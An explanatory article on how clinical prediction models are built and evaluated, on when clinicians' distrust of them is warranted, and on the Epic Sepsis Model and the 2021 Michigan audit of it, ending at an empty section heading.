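# Clinical prediction models that clinicians were right to distrust

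## What clinical prediction models are and how their accuracy is measured

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate the chance that the patient has a condition now (a diagnostic model) or will develop one later (a prognostic model). Well-known examples are the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for bone fractures. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for this research, says that such models are mainly used to support decisions such as whether to order more tests or start treatment. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, by Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), points out that researchers publish thousands of models a year but very few enter routine care.

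Some prediction and advice systems used in hospitals turned out to be much worse than their vendors had claimed, and some clinicians had doubted them before this was known. The best-known are the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert in widely used hospital record software, and IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. To judge whether those clinicians had good reason for doubt, readers need to know something about how developers build these systems and what the published accuracy figures mean.

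### How developers build a model

Developers build models from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) advises them to decide, before working with the data, which patients the model is for, what it should predict, who will use it and which decision it should inform.

The developers then choose an outcome label, a rule that marks each past patient as having had the condition or not. The model learns to predict what the rule marks, including its mistakes. The rule is simple for death but harder to define for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, because the diagnosis is often uncertain. A common rule, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection, which researchers infer from antibiotics and laboratory cultures in the record, and a rise of at least two points on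 a scale of organ failure.

Clinicians must have a model's predictors, such as age, blood pressure or laboratory results, when they use it. A model meant for use before surgery, for example, cannot depend on a measurement taken during the operation (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*). Developers often neglect this requirement. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a review of 75 models for multiple sclerosis, of which 44 relied on predictors that ordinary clinics were unlikely to measure.

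Finally the developers fit a formula that connects predictors to outcome. The usual starting point for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression, in which each predictor x has a weight b:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The result always lies between 0 and 1. Software searches for the weights that make the predictions best match the recorded outcomes. Machine-learning methods such as neural networks replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, which often cannot be written as a simple equation.

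### From a score to the bedside

Hospital software can simply display the estimated risk as a number in the patient's chart. It can also warn a clinician when the number exceeds a set score, called the alert threshold. Some warnings are "hard stops", which block the screen until the clinician responds, while "soft stops" let the clinician carry on working. The software can also recommend an action. *Making predictions under interventions* gives the example of QRISK, a score that family doctors in the UK use to decide whether to offer a patient a statin. The cut-off is a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years.

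Even an accurate prediction can mislead doctors about which treatment to give. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for lung cancer patients with fast-growing tumours. A doctor might conclude that these patients will die too soon to benefit from palliative radiotherapy, and withhold it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the decision harms the patients who would have benefited most. The model would still test as accurate, because the untreated patients would die early, as predicted. Its estimates apply to patients treated as they were in the past, and withholding radiotherapy changes that treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a randomised trial, in which only some groups of clinicians get access to the model, as the ultimate test of whether using it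 helps patients.

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) agree in *Precision psychiatry* that clinicians cannot use a risk estimate to choose between two treatments, but argue that this does not make ordinary risk models useless or dangerous. The models can still identify people at high risk, to whom clinicians can offer something already known to work on average. A sepsis alert is mostly used this way, because it directs attention to a patient and a clinician decides what to do. A system that ranks cancer treatments, however, needs evidence that patients do better on the treatments it ranks highest.

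### The main measures

Developers report the AUC (area under the curve), also called the C-statistic, more often than any other figure. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. No fixed value marks a good AUC. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might count as high in one field and 0.6 in another, where prediction is harder.

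The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then be given a risk of about 1%.

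Calibration, which the AUC does not measure, is how closely a model's estimated risks match the observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 20% have the condition. The ovarian model had an AUC of 0.91 in new patients, yet 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted. Researchers often don't check calibration. Among published external tests of hospital early warning scores, 82% reported a measure of ranking but only 18% assessed calibration at all, according to the review *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*.

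Once a hospital sets an alert threshold, four more measures apply:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it.

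Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the model is right given the patient's true state, which nobody knows when the alert appears. Van Calster and colleagues call the predictive values more clinically relevant because they measure how often the model is right given whether it raised an alert, which the clinician does know.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition that a hypothetical model is meant to detect. At the chosen threshold, the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

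| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If the scores of ill and well patients follow bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.88, which is respectable. Yet the positive predictive value is only 40 out of 230, or 17%, so about five alerts in six are false. The negative predictive value is 760 out of 770, or nearly 99%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because 95% of the patients were well to begin with.

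The false alarms come from the rarity of the condition. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, set out the relation, in which prevalence means the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

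If 500 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 400 true alerts and 100 false ones, a positive predictive value of 80%. When prevalence is very low, even an excellent test can give more false positives than true ones. Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV on a test with almost 100% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. Because so few women like her carried the virus, the chance that she was infected was only about 4%.

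Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but misses more ill patients. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold that flags only 5% of the well patients would produce about 48 false alerts and catch only 26 of the 50 ill patients. Almost two thirds of the alerts would still be false.

The model with the higher AUC is not always more useful on a ward. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compared two sample scores. The first had an AUC of 0.93, but at a sensitivity of 85% only about 11% of its alerts were true, and staff would have had to answer 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients. The second had an AUC of 0.88, but at a sensitivity of 70%, 30% of its alerts were true, and there were only six a day. They conclude that the AUC can be falsely reassuring for warning systems that predict rare events. Van Calster and colleagues think this criticism of the AUC is misplaced, because it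 measures ranking properly whether a condition is rare or common. But they also hold that even a high AUC does not show that a model is useful, so on either view a hospital needs to know more before it switches on an alert.

A model's value also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be based on the medical consequences of each kind of error. Acting at a risk of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. At that ratio, the 190 false alarms in the example offset the benefit of about 21 of the 40 detected cases, leaving a gain of 19. If the staff would accept only four false alarms per detected case, the 190 would offset more than 47 cases, and the hospital would do better to ignore the model. Statisticians call this gain or loss, as a share of all patients, the net benefit. A model may therefore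 be worth having even when people complain, correctly, that most of its alerts are false.

### Why a vendor's figures can differ from a hospital's

Developers who test a model on the data they used to build it usually overestimate its accuracy, because the model has partly adapted to chance patterns in those data. This is called overfitting. Collins and colleagues demonstrated it with records of 20,207 injured patients. They drew samples of different sizes and fitted models to predict death within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. A model fitted to all the records had an AUC of 0.815. Models fitted to small samples had AUCs from 0.7 to just under 1 when tested on those same samples.

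The remedy is external validation, which tests the model on patients or hospitals other than those it was built on. This is far from routine. Of the 84 studies reviewed in *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, only 11 covered development, internal validation and external validation. The published tests probably also make models look more accurate than they are. Collins and colleagues suspect that developers are less likely to publish poor results, and add that outsiders cannot easily check a model when its owner keeps the details secret.

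An honest external test can still give a different result from the vendor's, because hospitals differ in their patients, their treatments and how they record both. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care records from the United States to 40,132 admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The AUC was 0.84 on American patients whom the developers had held back for testing, and 0.67 in Berlin. The outcome label also differed, because the Berlin data contained no laboratory cultures and the researchers had to infer infection from at least three days of antibiotics. It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the label and how much from the patients.

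The timing of the assessed predictions also affected the AUC. For the figures above, Do and colleagues assessed the model's predictions hour by hour and counted a high score as correct if sepsis began within the next six hours. When they instead assessed one prediction per patient, at a fixed time before onset, the AUC for the same model in the same hospital fell to 0.61. Other researchers use each patient's highest score. Do and colleagues warn that this can skew results, because patients who stay longer have more chances of a high score by luck alone.

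Reported accuracy also depends on the alert threshold. In the worked example, the same model has a sensitivity of 80% or 52%, depending on where the hospital sets the alert, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either. A buyer therefore learns little from a headline figure without knowing the patients, label, timing and threshold behind it. Riley and colleagues write that "a model is never completely validated", and pooling many studies does not solve the problem. In the review *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, 22 studies of models that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead had an average AUC of 0.926, but a new study's result would be likely to fall anywhere from 0.685 to 0.986.

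### How clinicians express distrust

The mildest form of distrust is the override, in which a clinician decides not to follow the model's output in one case. A single override is poor evidence about a model. In the worked example, a clinician with perfect judgement would override 190 of the 230 alerts even though the model was performing exactly as specified.

Habitual disregard is different, because the clinician no longer considers the case before dismissing the alert. Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022), in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, interviewed 15 nurses, physicians and other clinicians in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. One of them could not count the times they had clicked a sepsis alert away "just to get it off the screen". This clinician was often already confident in the treatment plan, and the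 alert offered only a set of vital signs. So the habit may come from badly timed or uninformative alerts as much as from a belief that the model is wrong. The sample was small and everyone in it had less than ten years of hospital experience, but it is enough to show that a count of dismissed alerts covers several different attitudes.

Clinicians also complain to colleagues or to the people who run the software. Those in the Pennsylvania interviews said that alerts came too often, were inaccurate and interrupted their work. One nurse wanted a system that would not react every time a patient's heart rate rose during a walk with the physical therapist. A complaint like this is more useful than an override because it describes a suspected fault that somebody can check.

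Distrust takes its strongest form when a hospital refuses to buy a model or switches off one it already has, because the decision binds every clinician there, including those who found the model helpful. Another nurse remembered an earlier sepsis alert that had picked up trends too slight for nursing staff to notice. She believed the hospital had withdrawn it because it went off so often and was not always right.

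## What makes distrust of a model justified

Sound models also make mistakes, so a hospital that withdraws an alert because it is sometimes wrong may be removing a sound model. Even if the model turns out to be faulty, the clinicians who doubted it may have had no good reason to.

A doctor who distrusts every algorithm will be right about every faulty one. If she encounters 100 models over her career and 40 are faulty, she can truthfully say, whenever an audit exposes one of the 40, that she never believed in it. But she also distrusted the 60 sound models, so she has not distinguished the faulty models from the sound ones, and her colleagues learn nothing about a new model from hearing that she distrusts it.

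Distrust of a model is vindicated if the model later proves faulty, whatever the grounds for the distrust. It is warranted if it is based on evidence, available at the time, that separates faulty models from sound ones. The clinician's distrust of the faulty models is vindicated but not warranted, because she has no such evidence.

Rejecting every model can be a reasonable default for a doctor when most of the models she encounters are poor. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that a general tendency to accept AI advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can make them worse when the person is more accurate. Her distrust would still not help a hospital decide which of its models to switch off.

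### Being right by luck

Philosophers make a similar distinction between true belief and knowledge. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. If William flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails, he does not know that it will, even if it does.

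Good evidence justifies a belief only if the belief is based on it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then decides that it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. Similarly, suppose a ward keeps a log of septic patients whom the alert missed, and a doctor who has never opened the log distrusts the alert because he dislikes the company that sells it. His distrust is not based on the evidence in the log, so it is at best vindicated.

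Even a belief that rests on good evidence can be true by luck, as Edmund Gettier argued in 1963. One encyclopedia gives the example of a man who sees a robot dog that looks real and concludes that there is a dog in the field. He is right, but only because a real dog is hiding nearby. In a hospital, a nurse might see alerts appear in the wrong patients' charts and reasonably conclude that the model is unreliable. If a display error is the cause, and the model also happens to be inaccurate for reasons she has not seen, she is right without having found the model's fault. Once technicians repair the display, she no longer has that reason to distrust the model, even though it is still inaccurate.

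One way to test whether someone was right by luck is to ask whether they would have held the belief even if it had been false. Robert Nozick made passing this test a condition of knowledge in 1981. Most philosophers now reject that condition, because it implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. That objection depends on far-fetched possibilities, and the test is still a useful check on clinicians. A doctor who distrusts every model fails it, because she would have distrusted each faulty model even if it had been sound.

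*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines distrust as warranted if it is caused by the system's real inability to do what people expect of it. Trust that comes from a polished interface and distrust that comes from a clumsy one are both unwarranted, because changing the quality of the predictions would not affect either.

If distrust is warranted only when a fault in the model causes it, nobody can have warranted distrust of a sound model. The evidence-based definition is more lenient. A clinician can have good evidence against a model that later proves sound, just as a doctor can reasonably suspect a disease that the patient turns out not to have. This definition is better suited to judging clinicians by what they could have known at the time.

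### What counts as failure

Distrust is vindicated only if the model fails, but people use "fail" to mean different things. A model may perform worse than its vendor claimed, leave patients no better off than usual care, or harm them. Jacovi and Miller argue that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to meet a particular expectation about its behaviour, which they call a "contract", and that any discussion of trust must specify which one. The same should apply to distrust, because a model can fail in one sense and succeed in another.

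A model that performs worse than advertised may still help patients. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 adults in a Cleveland emergency department to standard sepsis care or to the same care plus a warning flag in the record and a notice to the department's pharmacist. The flag came from Epic's sepsis warning system, according to a project member's article in AJMC, *Using AI to improve sepsis related outcomes by focusing less on tech*. Patients in the flag group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for those in standard care. Over 28 days, the flag group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the standard care group.

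The trial covered a single department and tested the flag together with the pharmacist's notice, so it cannot show how much the model contributed. In Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*, Tarabichi credits the care team, rather than the tool, with saving lives. Even so, a clinician could have been right to doubt Epic's accuracy figures but wrong to want the flag removed from this department.

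An alert can also be accurate without improving patients' outcomes. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of a pop-up warning about a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors often overlook. The software applied the standard diagnostic criteria to blood tests, so the patients it flagged had the condition by definition. The trial included 6,030 adults in six hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, received dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of those receiving usual care. Doctors did react to the alert, ordering intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% of the others. But they have few proven ways to limit this kind of injury, so recognising it more often may not help.

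Whether such alerts are "no better than usual care" also depends on the outcome measured and the type of study. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. They found no reduction in deaths but a lower risk of the kidney injury worsening. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies reported better patient outcomes, while randomised trials had less favourable results. A hospital that relied on simple before-and-after comparisons could easily have concluded that its sceptics were wrong.

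The trial by Wilson and colleagues also raised the possibility of harm. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those given usual care. The measured changes in treatment did not appear to explain the difference. Chance may account for some of it, because these hospitals supplied only 765 patients and the researchers grouped hospitals by teaching status after seeing the results. If the alert did cause harm, testing its accuracy would not have revealed it.

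A model's accuracy can rise even when its use harms patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, call a model harmful if its use leaves a group of patients worse off than before. They analysed a simplified setting in which doctors who had treated either everyone or no one began to treat according to the model's predictions. The model's AUC could then rise or fall, whether its use was harmful or beneficial.

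Suppose a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors give them an effective drug that nobody received before. Fewer of them have heart attacks than predicted, so the predictions look worse because the treatment worked. A clinician who notices that flagged patients usually stay well may be mistaking the model's benefit for a fault.

Critics and defenders therefore need to agree on what counts as failure before they see the results. Otherwise someone who doubted the kidney alert could cite the death figures as proof they were right, while someone who liked it could cite its correct diagnoses.

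### How much distrust reveals about a model

Once "faulty" is defined, every model falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is faulty and whether clinicians distrust it. The numbers in this table are illustrative and assume 100 models, 40 of them faulty, and clinicians who distrust 80% of the faulty models and 60% of the sound ones.

| | Clinicians distrust it | Clinicians trust it | Total |
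|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | Vindicated distrust: 32 | Unnoticed fault: 8 | 40 |
| Sound model | Mistaken distrust: 36 | Well-placed trust: 24 | 60 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

These clinicians distrust four in every five faulty models, but only 32 of the 68 models they distrust are faulty. Their distrust therefore raises the chance that a given model is faulty only slightly, from 40% to 47%.

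Now suppose the clinicians distrust only 20% of the sound models. They still distrust 32 faulty models but only 12 sound ones, so the probability that a model they distrust is faulty rises to 32 out of 44, or 73%. Their distrust is more informative only because they distrust fewer sound models.

The likelihood ratio expresses this in one number. Doctors use it to judge diagnostic tests. *Likelihood ratios* defines it for a positive result as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that a value of 1 has no diagnostic value. If clinicians' distrust is the test and a fault in the model is the disease, the formula becomes:

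likelihood ratio = share of faulty models that clinicians distrust / share of sound models that clinicians distrust

Multiplying the original odds of a fault by this ratio gives the new odds. The original odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. When clinicians distrust 60% of sound models, the ratio is 1.33, the new odds are 0.89, and the probability of a fault is 47%. When they distrust 20%, the ratio is 4, the new odds are 2.67, and the probability is 73%. For the doctor who distrusts everything, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 40%.

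Agreement among clinicians adds information only if they reached their views separately. If ten clinicians independently came to distrust a model, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, the probability of a fault would rise to about 92%. It would be only 47% if all ten were repeating one colleague's opinion.

A low ratio can arise because people detect errors poorly or because they are quick to distrust. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate these with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people detect errors from how inclined they are to report them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, such as accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not reveal shifts in how much evidence people require. Readiness to distrust may also depend partly on the person rather than the model. *The Importance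 of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which people's expertise and personality predicted their trust in AI.

Distrust is stronger evidence of a fault when it comes from clinicians who seldom distrust models. Suppose the clinicians who distrust 80% of faulty models and 60% of sound ones became much more reluctant to distrust any model, without getting better or worse at telling faulty models from sound ones. If their impressions of faulty and sound models follow bell curves of equal width, they might then distrust 20% of the faulty models and about 8% of the sound ones. A model they distrusted would have about a 64% chance of being faulty, instead of 47%, but they would miss 32 of the 40 faulty models.

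### From one wrong output to a faulty model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably in use. A nurse who knows that a patient's heart rate rose during a walk can dismiss the resulting alert and still trust the model. She would need stronger evidence to justify distrusting the model as a whole.

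The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a false alert or a missed case suggests that a model is worthless rather than useful. In the earlier worked example, about 83% of the useful model's alerts were false. If a worthless model flagged half of the same patients at random, 95% of its alerts would be false, so one false alert has a likelihood ratio of only 1.15. A missed case is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 2.5, because the useful model misses 20% of ill patients and the worthless one misses 50%. Twenty false alerts in a row, if they are independent, have a combined ratio of about 16, so a clinician who keeps count can justifiably come to distrust a model from events that are each very weak evidence.

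A single prediction can justify distrust if the clinician can see what produced it. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. They used software to list the words that contributed most to one of its predictions. The list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. They also cite a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome. A sound model would not rely on an ID number, so a doctor who saw that a model did would have good grounds to distrust all its predictions, including the correct ones.

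Distrust can also be limited to some patients. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) points out that people may care about which cases a model gets right, not only how many, and that human supervision may always be worth keeping if the model errs on cases that people judge correctly. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) holds that it is appropriate to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and to distrust it with others. For example, Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model performed worse in hospitals with more cancer patients. An oncologist might therefore have more reason to doubt its alerts than a colleague in another department.

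### Why famous cases cannot measure clinicians' skill

The best-known cases, the Epic Sepsis Model and Watson for Oncology, both belong in the cell for vindicated distrust. The other cells include real cases of models whose faults clinicians missed and accurate models that they rejected, but these are harder to find. A hospital that drops a sound model because its staff dislike it may never learn that the model was sound, and a fault that nobody suspects can stay hidden until someone audits the model.

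This is a selection effect, because the way cases come to attention determines what they seem to show. In the illustrative example, clinicians who distrust 60% of sound models and clinicians who distrust 20% both have 32 vindications. Anyone who collected only the vindications would see no difference between the two groups, although their likelihood ratios are 1.33 and 4. A doctor who distrusted every model would look best, with 40 vindications.

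More famous cases would not show how often clinicians detect faults, because in all of them clinicians distrusted a model that proved faulty. To measure that, researchers need a set of models chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a record of who distrusted each one before the results were known. A single case can still show what evidence the doubters had, and so whether their distrust was justified.

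Researchers can also test by experiment whether trust in a model is warranted. Jacovi and Miller suggest measuring people's trust in the model, changing its real quality, and then measuring their trust again. The change could be to handicap the model or replace it with one that is always right. The more people's trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted. A doctor who distrusts every model would give the same answer both times, which would suggest that the distrust was not warranted.

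## The first Epic Sepsis Model and the 2021 audit

Sepsis kills about 270,000 of the 1.7 million American adults who develop it each year, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But early signs such as fever and a fast heart rate also occur in many other illnesses. Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan, says in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards, but "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear".

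Many hospitals used to screen for sepsis with the SIRS criteria, a short checklist of signs of inflammation. Two clinicians on Epic's staff point out in the company's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) that women in labour can meet these criteria. The checklist frustrated many users. Epic presented its model as an improvement that identified more patients correctly and produced fewer alerts.

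### How Epic built version 1

Epic Systems makes the patient record software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems use. By 2021, 170 of its customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, had the sepsis model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic could release the model without a review by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the US.

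The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which is the weighted sum described earlier, fitted with a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic used about 405,000 patient encounters to develop it. These came from three health systems and dated from 2013 to 2015. The predictors covered demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The model produced a score from 0 to 100, which *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes as the estimated probability of developing sepsis.

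Epic took its outcome labels from billing codes, the diagnoses that a hospital lists when it charges for a stay. Singh objects that hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. The codes would probably also miss patients whose sepsis no doctor diagnosed, and the model would have learned from those patients as examples of people without sepsis.

Epic set the start of each patient's sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objects that the model therefore predicted whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although they are known to miss cases. Antibiotics were also among the predictors, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score.

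Epic's documents gave the model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

### What the Michigan audit found

Singh chaired a committee overseeing machine learning at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, which draws on a Wired article. He became curious about vendors who disclosed little about how their tools worked. Michigan had a licence for Epic's model, which nobody had independently validated.

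In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and other Michigan researchers published a validation of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a stay as sepsis if it met surveillance criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with measured signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of one another. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert because Michigan Medicine used that threshold.

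By this definition, 2,552 stays, or 6.6%, involved sepsis. The model generated alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 septic patients. The rest of the table can be calculated from those counts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552), so it missed about two in three septic patients. Its specificity was 83% (29,775 of 35,903). It produced alerts in 18% of all stays, and sepsis occurred in 12% of those (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to assess about eight patients for each case found. If they had reassessed patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case. The negative predictive value was 95%, but 93% of all patients did not have sepsis.

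An alert raised the probability of sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The AUC was 0.63, which means that if one patient with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. News reports wrongly described this as sorting patients correctly 63% of the time. The auditors also found the model poorly calibrated.

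The researchers then compared the alerts with what clinicians had done. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. An alert might have helped the other 183, who were 7% of all 2,552 septic patients. Pew Charitable Trusts reported that the model caught 7% of the patients who had not received timely antibiotics, but the counts put that share at about 21%. About 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed also received timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 who did not, so the model flagged 183 of about 870 patients whose treatment was late.

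Even 21% is a poor result. The model alerted on 18% of stays, and flagging that many stays at random would have caught about 157 of those patients.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from how sepsis was defined. Bennett and colleagues had tested the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017 and, like Epic, identified sepsis by billing codes. They found an AUC of 0.73, close to the bottom of Epic's range, compared with 0.62 for the warning score the hospitals already used.

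The definition of sepsis alone can greatly change a model's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters, using scores from the second version of Epic's model. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

A label can also change how useful the alerts appear. In Colorado, 44% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 12% in Michigan. But the Colorado researchers counted sepsis in 18% of stays, partly because of their label and partly because they studied selected wards, including intensive care. At that rate, about 30% of alerts would have been correct even with the sensitivity and specificity measured in Michigan.

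The timing of the scores matters even more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took the highest score before a cutoff time in each stay and varied the cutoff.

| Scores counted | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
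| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | 6% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% |

A blood culture tests for microbes in the blood, and doctors often order one when they strongly suspect sepsis. "Any sign of treatment" means an order for a culture, antibiotics, fluids or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients.

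The figure for the whole stay looks excellent, but it includes scores calculated after patients had developed sepsis, when a warning was no longer useful. It is unclear how much these late scores contributed to Epic's published AUC, but the Michigan results show that they can make a poor model look very good.

Even the AUC of 0.62 depended partly on what clinicians had already done. In 85% of the septic stays, they had ordered a test or treatment for sepsis before the patient met the formal definition. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the first such order, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance and flagged only one septic patient in five. About 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, the same rate as among patients in general, so an alert at that stage gave no indication of whether a patient had sepsis.

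### How a model can echo a doctor's suspicion

Suppose a doctor suspects a patient has an infection and orders antibiotics. The order appears in the record, and within 20 minutes the software recalculates the score, which rises because past patients with such orders often had sepsis. Some hours later the patient meets the definition of sepsis. Anyone evaluating the model counts the alert as a correct early prediction, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before it appeared.

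In a logistic model, an antibiotic order with a weight of 1.5 (an invented figure) would multiply the odds of sepsis by e^1.5, or about 4.5. That would raise a patient's score from 2 to 8, above Michigan's alert threshold, without any change in their condition.

Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who worked on the 2024 study, says in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The results fit this explanation. The AUC was 0.55 when the researchers excluded scores that came after the first order for antibiotics or fluids, and 0.49 when they excluded scores that came after the first diagnostic test, which usually happened earlier.

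A shortage of data could also explain the drop, because clinicians often act early in a stay, when the record holds few results. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. When they counted only scores from before any sign of treatment, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Lack of data therefore seems to account for part of the drop, and reliance on clinicians' decisions for at least some of the rest. The simple model also did almost as well as Epic's before patients met the definition of sepsis, even though it had no access to orders.

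The Colorado researchers had reported a sign of the same problem in 2019. In their hospitals, Epic's score reached the threshold of 5 a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, so staff might already have been investigating sepsis. The researchers suggested that the delay was partly because the model did not run in emergency departments or on some wards.

### Results from other hospitals

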